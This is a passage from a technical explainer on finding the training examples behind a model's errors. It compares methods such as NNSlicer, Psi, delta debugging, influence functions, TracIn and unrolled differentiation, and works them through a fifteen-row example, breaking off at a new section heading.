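A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which usually computes a weighted sum of the outputs of other neurons. In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) built NNSlicer, a tool that looks for the neurons and connections behind a particular output. They faced the same difficulty as Alice, because almost every neuron affects every output to some extent, so they measured the size of each contribution and kept only the larger ones.

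NNSlicer works in three stages:

1. It runs all the training images through the network and records each neuron's average output.
2. It runs the image of interest and records how far each neuron's output is from its average.
3. Starting from the chosen output, it goes back one layer at a time. It estimates how much each connection contributed to the neuron it feeds, and drops the connections whose combined effect falls below a threshold.

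The user sets the threshold, which partly determines the size of the slice. Unlike an ordinary program slice, this slice omits connections that affected the result only slightly.

To test whether the tool kept the right parts, Zhang and colleagues used it to shrink a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They chose a few classes at a time and removed the 55% of weights that contributed least to them. Without retraining, the smaller network was still about 80% accurate on the chosen classes. This suggests that much of the network is unimportant for any one group of outputs. Computing a slice for one image took about 40 seconds on a network with 300,000 parameters and about nine minutes on one with 11 million.

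This can help someone who wants to know which part of a network produced an answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of suspect training examples. In the fifteen-row model, a truck isn't small, so its score uses only the wheels parameter a, and a slice of that score can leave out b. Yet the value of a still depends on all fifteen labels. Even the cats' labels each have a weight of −1/15 in it, although cats have no wheels. Similarly, every weight that NNSlicer keeps was learned from the whole dataset.

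### Recording every contribution

Another possibility is to keep a complete record of each example's role in training. *ProvQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) presents a database system that does this for models trained through database queries. In every iteration, the system records the model's prediction for each training example, the example's contribution to the gradient, and the total of all contributions.

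The motivating example is a bank analyst whose manager worries that a loan model favours one racial group. The model's parameter for race is one of the smallest, so the parameters alone don't explain the problem. With the full record, the analyst can look up how much each past customer's data changed each parameter in each of 100 iterations.

The record contains the complete provenance, which confirms the dependence argument. Akinwale and Lee note that each parameter update depends on all the training examples and on the previous parameters, so the provenance of a finished parameter covers every example in every iteration. The support vector machine, one of the five kinds of model they support, is a partial exception, because an example contributes exactly zero in any iteration where the model already classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin. But when training starts with parameters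 close to zero, few examples are likely to have such a margin, so most contribute early on.

The record is large. For a dataset of 4,600 emails with 57 features each, it has 262,000 entries per iteration, or about 26 million over 100 iterations. Training a logistic regression model on these emails took 272.80 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for Radlog, a system that trains the same model without recording provenance. This fivefold difference was the largest the researchers measured, but recording provenance probably doesn't account for all of it, since the two systems also run their queries differently. On a larger dataset of web pages, their cluster of seven machines completed 100 iterations only with a quarter of the data. The researchers leave neural networks to future work.

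Their experiments measure running time, not whether the record helps anyone find faulty examples. To find them, someone would have to reduce millions of entries to a short list. There is more than one way to do this, but the natural one is to add up how much each example's contributions raised or lowered the score in question.

In the fifteen-row example, this puts the five mislabelled cars at the top, because their contributions raise the new car's score in every iteration. The result for the cats depends on how long training lasts. Their contributions raise the new car's score at first, but lower it once the model's score for cats exceeds 1. With a step size of 0.05, a cat's total effect is positive after ten iterations and negative after a hundred, although the parameters change little over the last eighty. A different rule, such as counting only the final iteration, would use the same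 record but give a different answer about which rows look responsible.

Recording can add much less overhead if it doesn't have to be complete. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) stored a compressed version of each example's gradient while adapting a language model with a billion parameters to new data. This added 2.6% to the training time, and 11.3% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for ProvQML, because the models, hardware and level of detail differ, but they suggest that the overhead of tracking examples need not be the main obstacle.

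Getting a useful ranking from the stored gradients was harder. When Nautival planted wrong labels in the training data, ranking examples by their estimated effect on the model found the mislabeled ones no better than the simpler methods of ranking by gradient size or by how similar the model's internal representations of the examples were.

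## Scoring labels by the probability that they suffice to cause the failure

Chakarov and colleagues built Psi for problems like Alice's misclassified car, where changing any single label makes no difference. They explain it with an election that candidate A wins by 56 votes to 45. None of the 56 voters decided the result alone, because A would still have won if any one of them had switched.

Psi accounts for how the other votes might have gone. If they had split 50 to 50, one voter would have decided the election. A voter matters more if their vote would be decisive in more of these possible elections. In US presidential elections, California had 55 electoral votes and Wyoming had 3. California could change the result whenever the margin among the other states was below 55, which happens in many more possible elections than the margin below 3 that Wyoming would need.

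For a trained model, the training labels are the votes and the prediction is the result. A world is one way of filling in all the training labels. An intervention sets one label in a world to a chosen value and leaves the others alone, and retraining shows what the model would then have predicted. Psi scores each label by its probability of sufficiency, a measure defined by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation:

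PS(label) = Pr(restoring the recorded label causes the failure, given that the label differs from the record and the failure is absent)

If the other 100 voters choose at random, a voter who chose A has a score of about 0.15. That is, among the elections in which this voter chooses B and A loses, switching the vote to A would make A win in about 15% of them.

### Scores for the fifteen rows

In the fifteen-row example, suppose each car's label could be animal or vehicle with equal probability, while the trucks and cats keep their recorded labels. The new car's score under least squares is still the sum of the truck and cat labels plus twice the sum of the car labels, divided by 15. A score of exactly 0 counts as vehicle here.

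Scoring one car's label starts with setting it to vehicle. The other four cars can be labelled in 16 ways, and the failure is absent in the 11 that have at most two cars labelled as animals. Restoring the recorded label brings the failure back in 6 of those 11, the ones with exactly two cars labelled as animals. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 6/11, or about 0.55.

For a cat, the labels of all five cars can vary, which gives 32 worlds. With the cat relabelled as a vehicle, the failure is absent in 26 of them. Restoring the cat's label brings the failure back in 10 of those 26, so the cat's score is 10/26, or 0.38. In those 10 worlds, the new car's score was exactly 0 before the cat's label was restored. Chakarov and colleagues count 0 as animal, so under their rule the cat's score would be 0. Exact ties should be rare with real data.

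A truck's label scores 0, because restoring it can only push the new car towards vehicle.

The cars rank first, as they should, but the correctly labelled cats score only slightly lower. The scores also depend on which worlds are possible. If each of the fifteen labels independently has a 10% probability of differing from the record, a car scores 0.86 and a cat 0.65.

Someone debugging a model might prefer to ask the reverse question of whether changing the label would remove the failure, given that the label is as recorded and the failure occurs. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability that it would the probability of necessity. It is much lower here because, in most worlds close to the record, too few other labels have changed for changing this one to remove the failure. The table also includes the score that Psi's faster program, described below, would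 give.

| Possible worlds | Measure | Car | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car labels at even odds | Sufficiency | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Every label differs with probability 10% | Sufficiency | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Every label differs with probability 10% | Necessity | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Every label differs with probability 10% | Psi's faster program | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

The order is the same in every row, but a score such as 0.4 means little unless we know which worlds and which measure produced it.

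### How Psi computes the scores

With 2,000 training examples there are 2^2000 worlds, and an exact calculation would have to train a model in each. Psi estimates the scores by sampling instead:

1. It draws a world, with most labels as recorded.
2. It estimates whether the failure occurs in that world, and discards the world if it does.
3. For each label that differs from the record, it restores that label alone and checks whether the failure comes back.
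4. After many worlds, it ranks the labels by how often restoring them brought the failure back.

Drawing worlds close to the recorded labels assumes that few labels are wrong, which conflicts somewhat with the problem Psi is meant to solve. If many wrong labels cause a failure together, the failure disappears only in worlds where several of them have changed, and such worlds are rarely drawn when most labels stay as recorded. In the fifteen-row example with 10% changes, the failure is absent in only 3% of worlds, so Psi would discard the other 97%. For a large dataset with a systematic error, the share of worlds without the failure could be much smaller.

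Checking every changed label in the same world takes much less work than drawing a separate set of worlds for each label. Chakarov and colleagues present the two programs as equivalent, but they return different numbers. The slower program excludes worlds in which the label matches the record, as the definition requires, while the faster one counts them as zeros. With car labels at even odds, the faster program gives a car a score of 6/16 instead of 6/11.

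This may be a better score for ranking. It equals the probability of sufficiency multiplied by the share of failure-free worlds in which the label differs, so it favours labels that are often corrected when the failure disappears. In the table, it separates cars from cats more clearly.

### Replacing retraining with a weighted sum

Even with shared samples, training a model for every world would take too long. Psi therefore trains the real model once, records some intermediate values, and uses them to estimate the effect of other labels.

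For logistic regression, the method keeps the parameters from just before the last step of gradient descent and recomputes only that step with the new labels. It also holds fixed each example's factor of (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. (Some of the published formulas have p here, but the derivation requires 1 − p.) The test example's score is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the training labels. A label's weight is the step size times (1 − p) times the similarity between its example and the test example, measured by the dot product of their features.

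This assumes that the scores of training examples before the last step would have been much the same with other labels. That may be reasonable for a few changed labels, but the approximation also leaves out the effect of those labels in earlier steps. In the fifteen-row least-squares model, taking one more step of size 0.05 from the finished parameters lowers the new car's score by 0.2 for each corrected car, whereas full retraining lowers it by 0.267. By this estimate, four corrections are needed instead of three. With a step size of 0.01, even correcting all five cars would leave the score at 0.467. A car's label still has twice the effect of a cat's, so the ranking of the labels is correct even though the predicted result of correcting them is wrong.

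For boosted trees, Psi holds the splits and the scores from earlier trees fixed. Under the loss function it uses, flipping a label changes that example's residual (the error that earlier trees left) by a fixed amount, however well those trees fit the example. The leaf's scaling factor doesn't change. So each flip shifts the score of each leaf containing the example by a known amount, and Psi can calculate all these shifts from one training run.

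With the weighted sums, flipping a given label changes the test score by the same amount in every world. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, we can compare two labels that both push towards the failure. Changing the one with the larger effect removes the failure in more worlds, and the failure stays away in fewer of those worlds once the label is restored. That label's probability of sufficiency is therefore at least as high. For a single failure, Psi could get the same ranking by sorting the labels by their effects, without drawing any worlds. Chakarov and colleagues don't mention this.

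Sampling provides a scale for the scores. It can also change the ranking when some labels are more doubtful than others or when the developer wants to explain several failures at once.

### Tests with planted errors

Chakarov and colleagues tested Psi by corrupting 10% of the training labels in four datasets. They ran Psi on the test examples that the corruption caused the model to misclassify, and counted how many of the labels Psi returned had been corrupted. They then flipped all the returned labels without inspecting them, retrained the model, and measured its error on separate validation data.

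Two of the four datasets had systematic errors. The 2,000 film reviews described earlier had errors tied to a chosen word, and the researchers marked everyone in one demographic group as a high earner in a set of 4,000 census records. The other two datasets were synthetic, with two features and random errors. One had 1,000 points in two well-separated clusters, and the other had 2,000 points in a concentric arrangement.

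| Dataset | Model | Precision | Validation error: clean, corrupted, after flipping | Run time for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Logistic regression | 0.58 | 0.14, 0.24, 0.19 | 24 min |
| | Boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.21 | |
| Census income | Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.19, 0.25, 0.23 | 58 min |
| | Boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.18, 0.24, 0.19 | |
| Two clusters | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 12 min |
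| | Boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | |
| Concentric | Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.48 | 14 min |
| | Boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 | |

The paper calls the numbers in the third column "accuracy" and defines them in two ways. In the text, accuracy is the share of returned labels that were corrupted, usually known as precision. In the caption to the results, it is the share of corrupted labels that Psi found, usually known as recall. The text compares the numbers with a 10% success rate for random picks, which only makes sense for precision, so that is the more likely meaning. (The text also gives 34% where the results list 0.38 for boosted trees on the two clusters.)

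A tool could reach a precision of 1.00 by returning one wrong label and missing 199, because precision doesn't measure how many of the wrong labels a tool finds. The validation errors suggest that Psi found many of the systematic errors, but not all. With boosted trees on film reviews, every label Psi returned was corrupted, yet flipping them undid only 0.05 of the 0.08 increase in error.

Boosted trees did better than logistic regression on systematic errors. Chakarov and colleagues think this is because fewer labels affect each prediction in boosted trees. In logistic regression, every label has a small effect, so more correct labels can rank near the top.

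With logistic regression on film reviews, 42% of the labels Psi returned were not corrupted, but flipping all the returned labels still lowered the validation error from 0.24 to 0.19. Developers are meant to check each label before changing it.

### Why Psi missed most random errors

Psi requires failures, and the small changes in validation error show that random errors caused few. Chakarov and colleagues also argue that the added errors were indistinguishable from noise already in the data, since logistic regression had an error of 0.47 before they added them.

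Logistic regression separates classes with a straight line, which fits a concentric arrangement poorly. This probably explains more of its 0.47 error than noise does, because boosted trees had an error of only 0.09 on the same data. The factor of (1 − p) helps explain why Psi failed to separate wrong labels from correct ones. A model that performs close to chance gives nearly every label a probability of about 0.5, so all the labels get similar factors. In the two-cluster dataset, a good model gives most correct labels a probability near 1 and most wrong ones a probability near 0. The wrong labels therefore get much larger weights, which is consistent with the precision of 0.93.

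This doesn't explain why boosted trees reached only 0.38 on the clusters. Random errors raised their validation error by just 0.01 there, which may have left too few failures to trace.

### Choosing a threshold and combining failures

To find out how high a score should be before a developer acts on it, Chakarov and colleagues flipped labels in descending order of score. The validation error of logistic regression fell until the scores dropped to about 0.28, and then rose. They suggest plotting this curve to choose a threshold for a new dataset.

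The procedure seems more useful than the threshold of 0.28. That value depends on how Psi draws its worlds and how the faster program counts, so there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. The curve requires validation data with reliable labels. If Alice's faulty script had labelled her validation set too, correcting the training cars would increase the validation error.

Psi can trace several misclassifications together by treating them as one failure, which occurs only if the model gets all of them wrong. On film reviews, adding 18 test examples raised precision from 0.45 to 0.54. The extra examples probably help because a correct label may happen to influence one failing review, while a systematic error influences many.

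### Delta debugging over labels

Chakarov and colleagues considered delta debugging but rejected it. They argue that a misclassification usually has several causes, and that it isn't clear how delta debugging would search all the subsets of wrong labels.

The argument is weak, because delta debugging was designed to avoid searching all subsets. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) gives a maximum of n² + 3n tests for n elements, or about 4 million for 2,000 labels. That would be far too many if each test required training a model, but with Psi's approximation each test only requires summing 2,000 numbers.

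A better reason to reject delta debugging is that most of the labels in the set it returns may be correct. In the fifteen-row example, it could return three cars or, if a score of 0 counts as vehicle, one car and three cats. The result depends on the order in which it tries the labels. Psi's ranking at least puts the cars first.

Delta debugging may work better on whole data sources than on single labels. Cleve and Zeller used it on a 178,000-line update that broke a program. They split the update into 8,721 changes, and the method found the one responsible in 470 tests. Grouping related changes by function reduced this to 97 tests. A developer whose model broke after an update could do the same with the files added to the training data. Because neural network training involves chance, the developer would need a version of delta debugging that can handle varying test results, such as one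 of those in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation also covers elections that no single vote decides. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if changing the event would have changed the outcome under some setting of the other variables. Further conditions keep the definition from counting too many events as causes.

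Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate these conditions with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is a cause, because it would have decided the outcome if Billy hadn't thrown. Billy's isn't, because the definition takes into account that his rock never hit the bottle.

Chakarov and colleagues give two reasons for not using this definition. One is that it only determines whether something is a cause, so it can't rank labels. But Chockler and Halpern had already proposed a graded version, the degree of responsibility, in 2004. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. A voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1 after a 6–5 vote and 1/6 after an 11–0 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies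 the measure to two voters who control 8 and 3 votes and support the same candidate, and gets 1 and 1/2. The measure can therefore distinguish a state with many electoral votes, such as California, from one with few, such as Wyoming.

Still, this measure would have helped Alice less than Psi's. In the fifteen-row example, after two cars are relabelled, relabelling either a third car or a cat can change the result, so both have a responsibility of 1/3. The degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make a label decisive, whereas the probability of sufficiency also depends on how many ways there are.

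Their other reason is that checking the definition can require considering exponentially many possibilities. This is correct in general. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete under the original definition when variables have two values, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They prove that it is harder still under the updated definition. These results describe the worst case, and *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses software for logic problems to check causes in models with two-valued variables. But *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, by Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), still describes exact methods as limited to toy-sized models.

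Computing the probability of sufficiency exactly would also take exponential time, so Psi estimates it by sampling. Urbaniak and colleagues take a similar approach to actual causation, averaging over many settings rather than searching for one in which an event matters. They acknowledge that sampling can miss a rare setting that shows the dependence. Psi can likewise miss rare worlds in which the failure is absent.

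Leaving out actual causation probably matters little for Psi. The definition is most useful when it matters which chain of events led to the outcome, as with the two rocks. In Psi's model, every label feeds directly into the prediction, with no intermediate events.

### Looking for the smallest change that fixes the failure

Also in 2016, Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, proposed searching for a small change to the training labels that would correct the failure. They look for the change that minimises

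error on the failing test examples + λ × size of the change.

The number λ sets how strongly the method favors small changes. A small change gives the developer less to read and is less likely to damage other predictions.

For least squares, they solve this without approximating the training, because the retrained parameters are an exact weighted sum of the labels. With one failing example, and size measured as the total absolute change, the best solution changes only the labels with the largest weight, which in the fifteen-row example are those of the five cars. But the method treats labels as ordinary numbers, so it could bring the new car's score down to −1 by changing a single car's label from 1 to −11.5 and leaving the other four wrong. Its weights are therefore more useful for ranking labels than for repairing them. If Psi used the same weights, it would rank the labels in the same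 order for a single failure.

The weights measure a kind of similarity between training and test examples. For models without an exact solution, Cadamuro and colleagues use other measures of similarity. For boosted trees, they treat two examples as similar if they take similar paths from the root of each tree to a leaf.

They tested this on 500,000 flights, using a model that predicts delays of more than 15 minutes. For several hundred wrong predictions, they changed the labels of 10 to 100 similar flights and retrained the model. When they changed fewer labels, choosing flights by their paths often improved the wrong prediction several times as much as choosing them by their features alone. Accuracy on other flights barely changed. They hadn't planted any wrong labels, so the experiment measures how well the method changes a prediction, not how well it finds wrong labels.

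In *Debugging Machine Learning*, the same researchers describe a model that rated proposed spelling corrections for Microsoft's Bing search engine. After its developers retrained it with new data sources, it gave a high rating to shortening "Portland or" to "Portland", although "or" stood for Oregon. The model had hundreds or thousands of trees, and its training data had millions of entries, so nobody could inspect either by hand.

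Three of the five most influential training examples had wrong labels. "Dayton-TN" shortened to "Dayton" and "Cascadia,OR" shortened to "cascadia" were both labelled "Perfect", and "F-statistics" shortened to "statistics" was also labelled as acceptable. The other two examples had correct labels, and all five had nearly the same influence score, from 0.928 to 0.958. The developers noticed the pattern and traced it to a mistake in how one training file was labelled. Fixing the file and retraining corrected the failure and improved the model overall.

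This is a single success with no comparison to other methods. Delta debugging might also have worked, since the developers had an older model and a list of new data sources. Still, the case shows that a short list can be useful even if two of its five labels are correct, because the developers needed only enough examples to recognise what had gone wrong.

Cadamuro and colleagues' method has exact solutions only for least squares and Gaussian processes, which also predict a number from weighted training labels. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) notes that influence functions, which use gradients to estimate an example's effect, can extend the approach to many more models and to class labels.

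Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, tried this for logistic regression on five datasets. They estimated the effect of flipping each label and added up the effects, largest first, until the total was enough to reverse the prediction. They then flipped those labels and retrained. Depending on the dataset, the method found a set of labels for 61% to 100% of test examples, and retraining reversed the prediction in 51% to 87% of those cases. Adding up separately estimated effects can therefore fail often, even for a simple model.

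Many of the sets contained less than 2% of the training labels, and a small set could sometimes reverse a high-confidence prediction. In another test, Yang, Xu and Yu gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with tag X, an average of 60% of the labels in the set came from the corrupted group, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. The higher share shows that the method responded to the planted error, but an average of 40% of the labels it selected for tag X were uncorrupted.

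*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) narrows the search by using expert-verified examples in addition to the failure itself. It looks for the smallest set of label changes that makes the model agree with those examples.

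## Estimating an example's influence from gradients

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang revived them for machine learning in 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They give approximate effects for any model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters. Researchers also use them on neural networks, where the theory holds only roughly.

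### Deriving the formula

An example's gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the example's loss rises as that parameter increases. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss. There, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero, since otherwise a small move could lower the total further.
2. Suppose one example now has a weight of 1 + ε, where ε is tiny. At the old parameters, the gradients no longer cancel out. They add up to ε times that example's gradient.
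3. The parameters have to move until the total is zero again. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, gives the change in the total gradient for any small move. Its inverse therefore gives the move needed for a given change, which is −ε × inverse Hessian × training gradient.
4. Multiplying this move by the gradient of the test example's loss gives the change in that loss.

Removing an example takes its weight from 1 to 0, so ε is −1 and the minus signs cancel:

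change in test loss ≈ test gradient × inverse Hessian × training gradient.

The derivation is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight. Using the formula to estimate the effect of removing the example means assuming that the effect keeps growing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero.

The training gradient is large when the model assigns a low probability p to the recorded label. In logistic regression, this is due to the factor (1 − p). The test gradient shows which parameters affect the failing prediction.

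The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data by limiting parameter changes that would raise the loss on many other examples. Koh and Liang showed why this matters with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s made a new 7 harder for the model to recognise. Without the inverse Hessian, all the training 7s appear to help, because pixel values are never negative.

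A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never build it. Instead, they find the inverse Hessian times the test gradient by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. They do this once per test example, then take one dot product per training example.

The estimates were checked by removing single images of digits from the training data and retraining. For logistic regression, the estimates closely matched the actual changes. For a small neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

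### Removing one car and removing five

The fifteen-row example is small enough to apply the formula by hand. If the loss is half the squared difference between score and label, an example's gradient is (score − label) × features. A mislabelled car has a score of 0.667 and a label of 1, so its gradient is −0.333 × (1, 1). The Hessian's rows are (10, 5) and (5, 10), the same numbers as in the two equations for a and b.

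To estimate the change in the new car's score instead of its loss, we replace the test gradient with the car's features, (1, 1). Multiplying them by the inverse Hessian gives (1/15, 1/15). The dot product with the training gradient is −0.333 × 2/15, or −0.044. Retraining without the training car changes the score by −0.051.

The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the car that we want to remove. Part of the resistance to the move comes from the car itself, and that part disappears along with it. This makes little difference for one car, but the error grows quickly when we add up estimates:

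| Mislabelled cars removed | New car's score, from added estimates | New car's score, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.489 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.000 |

Each estimate assumes that the other four mislabelled cars stay in the data, where they would keep the new car's score high. The sum of the five estimates is therefore only a third of the actual change.

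Correcting labels works better in this example. We estimate the effect of a new label by subtracting the old gradient and adding the new one. This gives −0.267 per car, exactly the effect of retraining, and the effects of several corrections also add up exactly. This is because the Hessian of least squares depends only on the features, which stay in the data when a label changes. For most other models, adding up the effects of corrections is also only approximate.

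Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested sums of individual examples' influence estimates on real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and formed 1,700 groups of training examples in each, each group with 0.25% to 25% of the data. They built many of the groups from similar examples to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The estimates still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual effects, but usually understated the size of those effects.

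However, the understatement wasn't consistent for groups whose removal lowers the test loss, which are the groups a developer looks for when debugging. A likely reason is that the loss cannot fall below zero, but the estimated decrease has no limit.

Koh and colleagues also examined a more accurate estimate that recomputes the Hessian without the group. This estimate is exact for least squares, so it would correctly predict a score of 0 after removing all five cars. But it requires inverting a new Hessian for every group, which is too slow when searching through many groups. They also constructed counterexamples in which ordinary estimates rank groups badly, so the high correlations on those datasets are not guaranteed on others.

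Adding up estimates also affects which examples appear on a short list. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) argue in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that picking the examples with the highest scores over-counts near-duplicates. They instead select the examples that together most reduce uncertainty about a prediction, so a near-copy of an example already on the list adds little.

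A more varied list may help explain a prediction, but it seems less suitable for finding systematic errors, because several similar examples with the same wrong label are a useful clue. The uncertainty in Tailor and colleagues' method also doesn't depend on the labels, so the five cars would get the same scores whether their labels were right or wrong.

### Why self-influence finds some wrong labels

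Influence functions can also help find wrong labels without a failing test example. Self-influence is an example's influence on its own loss, or roughly how much worse the model would predict the example's recorded label if it were trained without that example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that an example resembling many others has low self-influence, because the model learns the same thing from the others. The model usually can't learn a mislabelled example's label from other examples, so it predicts that label badly unless it trains on that example.

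In 2017, Koh and Liang tested whether self-influence helps find mislabeled emails in a spam filter's training data. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of about 4,100 training emails, trained a logistic regression model, and simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects the flipped labels. Over 40 repetitions, checking in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

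Random flips are an easy case, however. If only one of the five cars in the fifteen-row example is mislabelled, its self-influence is more than five times that of any other row. But when all five have the same wrong label, the model fits them as well as it fits the trucks and cats, and all fifteen rows have exactly the same self-influence. Self-influence would not have helped Alice, although ranking the rows by their influence on her misclassified car puts the five mislabelled cars at the top.

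### TracIn

In 2020, researchers at Google proposed a simpler method called TracIn, which needs no Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that each use of a training example moves the parameters against its gradient. If the step is small, it lowers the loss on a test example by about

step size × (training gradient · test gradient).

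The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. TracIn adds these products over all the steps that used the example. A positive total means the example lowered the test loss during training, and a negative total means the example raised the loss. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much space, so the practical version uses only checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

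*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the checkpoint version has the side benefit of giving two identical examples the same score. The step-by-step version almost always gives them different scores, because training uses them at different moments.

TracIn measures an example's effect during training, whereas influence functions estimate what would have happened without the example. If an influential record appears twice, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, but TracIn still assigns influence to both. TracIn also doesn't account for how later training steps respond to earlier ones. If an example pushed the parameters in a bad direction early on, its score includes the full damage even if the rest of training undid it.

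Pruthi and colleagues tested self-influence on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They gave 10% of the images the incorrect label that a trained model scored highest, which lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Checking those 10,000 images would uncover over 4,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random sample of the same size. The comparison used only the network's last layer, because computing the Hessian for the whole network would have taken too long.

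Later tests found smaller differences. In *f-INE* (2025), which compares methods on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels changed at random, TracIn found only a few percent more of the wrong labels than influence functions did. TracIn may also succeed simply because it measures gradient length. At a single checkpoint, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient times the step size, so self-influence and gradient length gave identical rankings in Nautiyal's test with planted wrong labels. Both ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one 79% of the time, compared with 70% for loss.

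### EK-FAC and unrolling

Other methods keep the Hessian but approximate it. The gradient for a neural network layer combines the layer's inputs with the error signals that come back from its outputs. K-FAC uses this structure to replace the layer's Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. The two matrices have a million entries each and are easy to invert. EK-FAC refines this approximation by re-estimating how strongly the loss curves along each direction these matrices define.

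EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable, but the formula still assumes that training reached a minimum. Unrolling avoids this assumption by treating the training run as one calculation and differentiating it. It follows the same path as Alice's backward search, from the prediction back through every training step, but it also computes how strongly each step affects the next.

*MAGIC* computes this derivative exactly. It starts with the effect of the final parameters on the test loss and goes back through training one step at a time, reloading the parameters and the batch of examples from each step. At each step, it records how much the weight of each example in the batch affected the test loss, then computes how the test loss depended on the parameters before that step. An example's influence is the sum of its recorded effects. This works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects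 on training, so some standard training procedures must be modified first.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) presents SOURCE, which saves computation by dividing training into a few segments. It treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each segment, so each segment needs only a calculation similar to an influence function. SOURCE was especially effective compared with other methods for networks that hadn't finished training or were trained in several stages.

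### Comparing estimates with retraining

To measure the accuracy of these methods, researchers usually compute the correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing random subsets. This is called the linear datamodeling score:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, 1% of it.
2. For each subset, add up the estimated effects of removing its examples.
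3. Retrain the model without the subset and record how the loss on a test example changes.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes, and average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means the estimates rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. The best results in 2025 and 2026 came from exact unrolling, which scored 0.96 for an image classifier in *MAGIC*, while older methods reached about 0.25. For a two-billion-parameter language model adapted to follow instructions, exact unrolling scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance.

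Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each amount of data removed. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied exact unrolling to language models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The table gives the main results:

| Source | Model and training covered | Data removed | Score |
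|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | Image classifier, full training | 1% | 0.96 |
| *MAGIC* | Language model, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier, full training | 1% | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier, full training | 5% | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | 1% or 5% | above 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152 million parameters, windows of 100 steps | random subsets | 0.86 to 0.99 |
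| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86 million parameters, full training | random subsets | 0.17 to 0.22 |

A high score doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the group of examples behind a failure. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 50 mislabelled cars. A random 1% of the data contains an average of 0.5 mislabelled cars, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of removing all 50. Adding up estimates failed for this kind of removal in the fifteen-row example.

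Scores can also be misleading because someone has manipulated them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a participant in distributed training can inflate its own score without making the model less accurate.

### Why deep networks are harder

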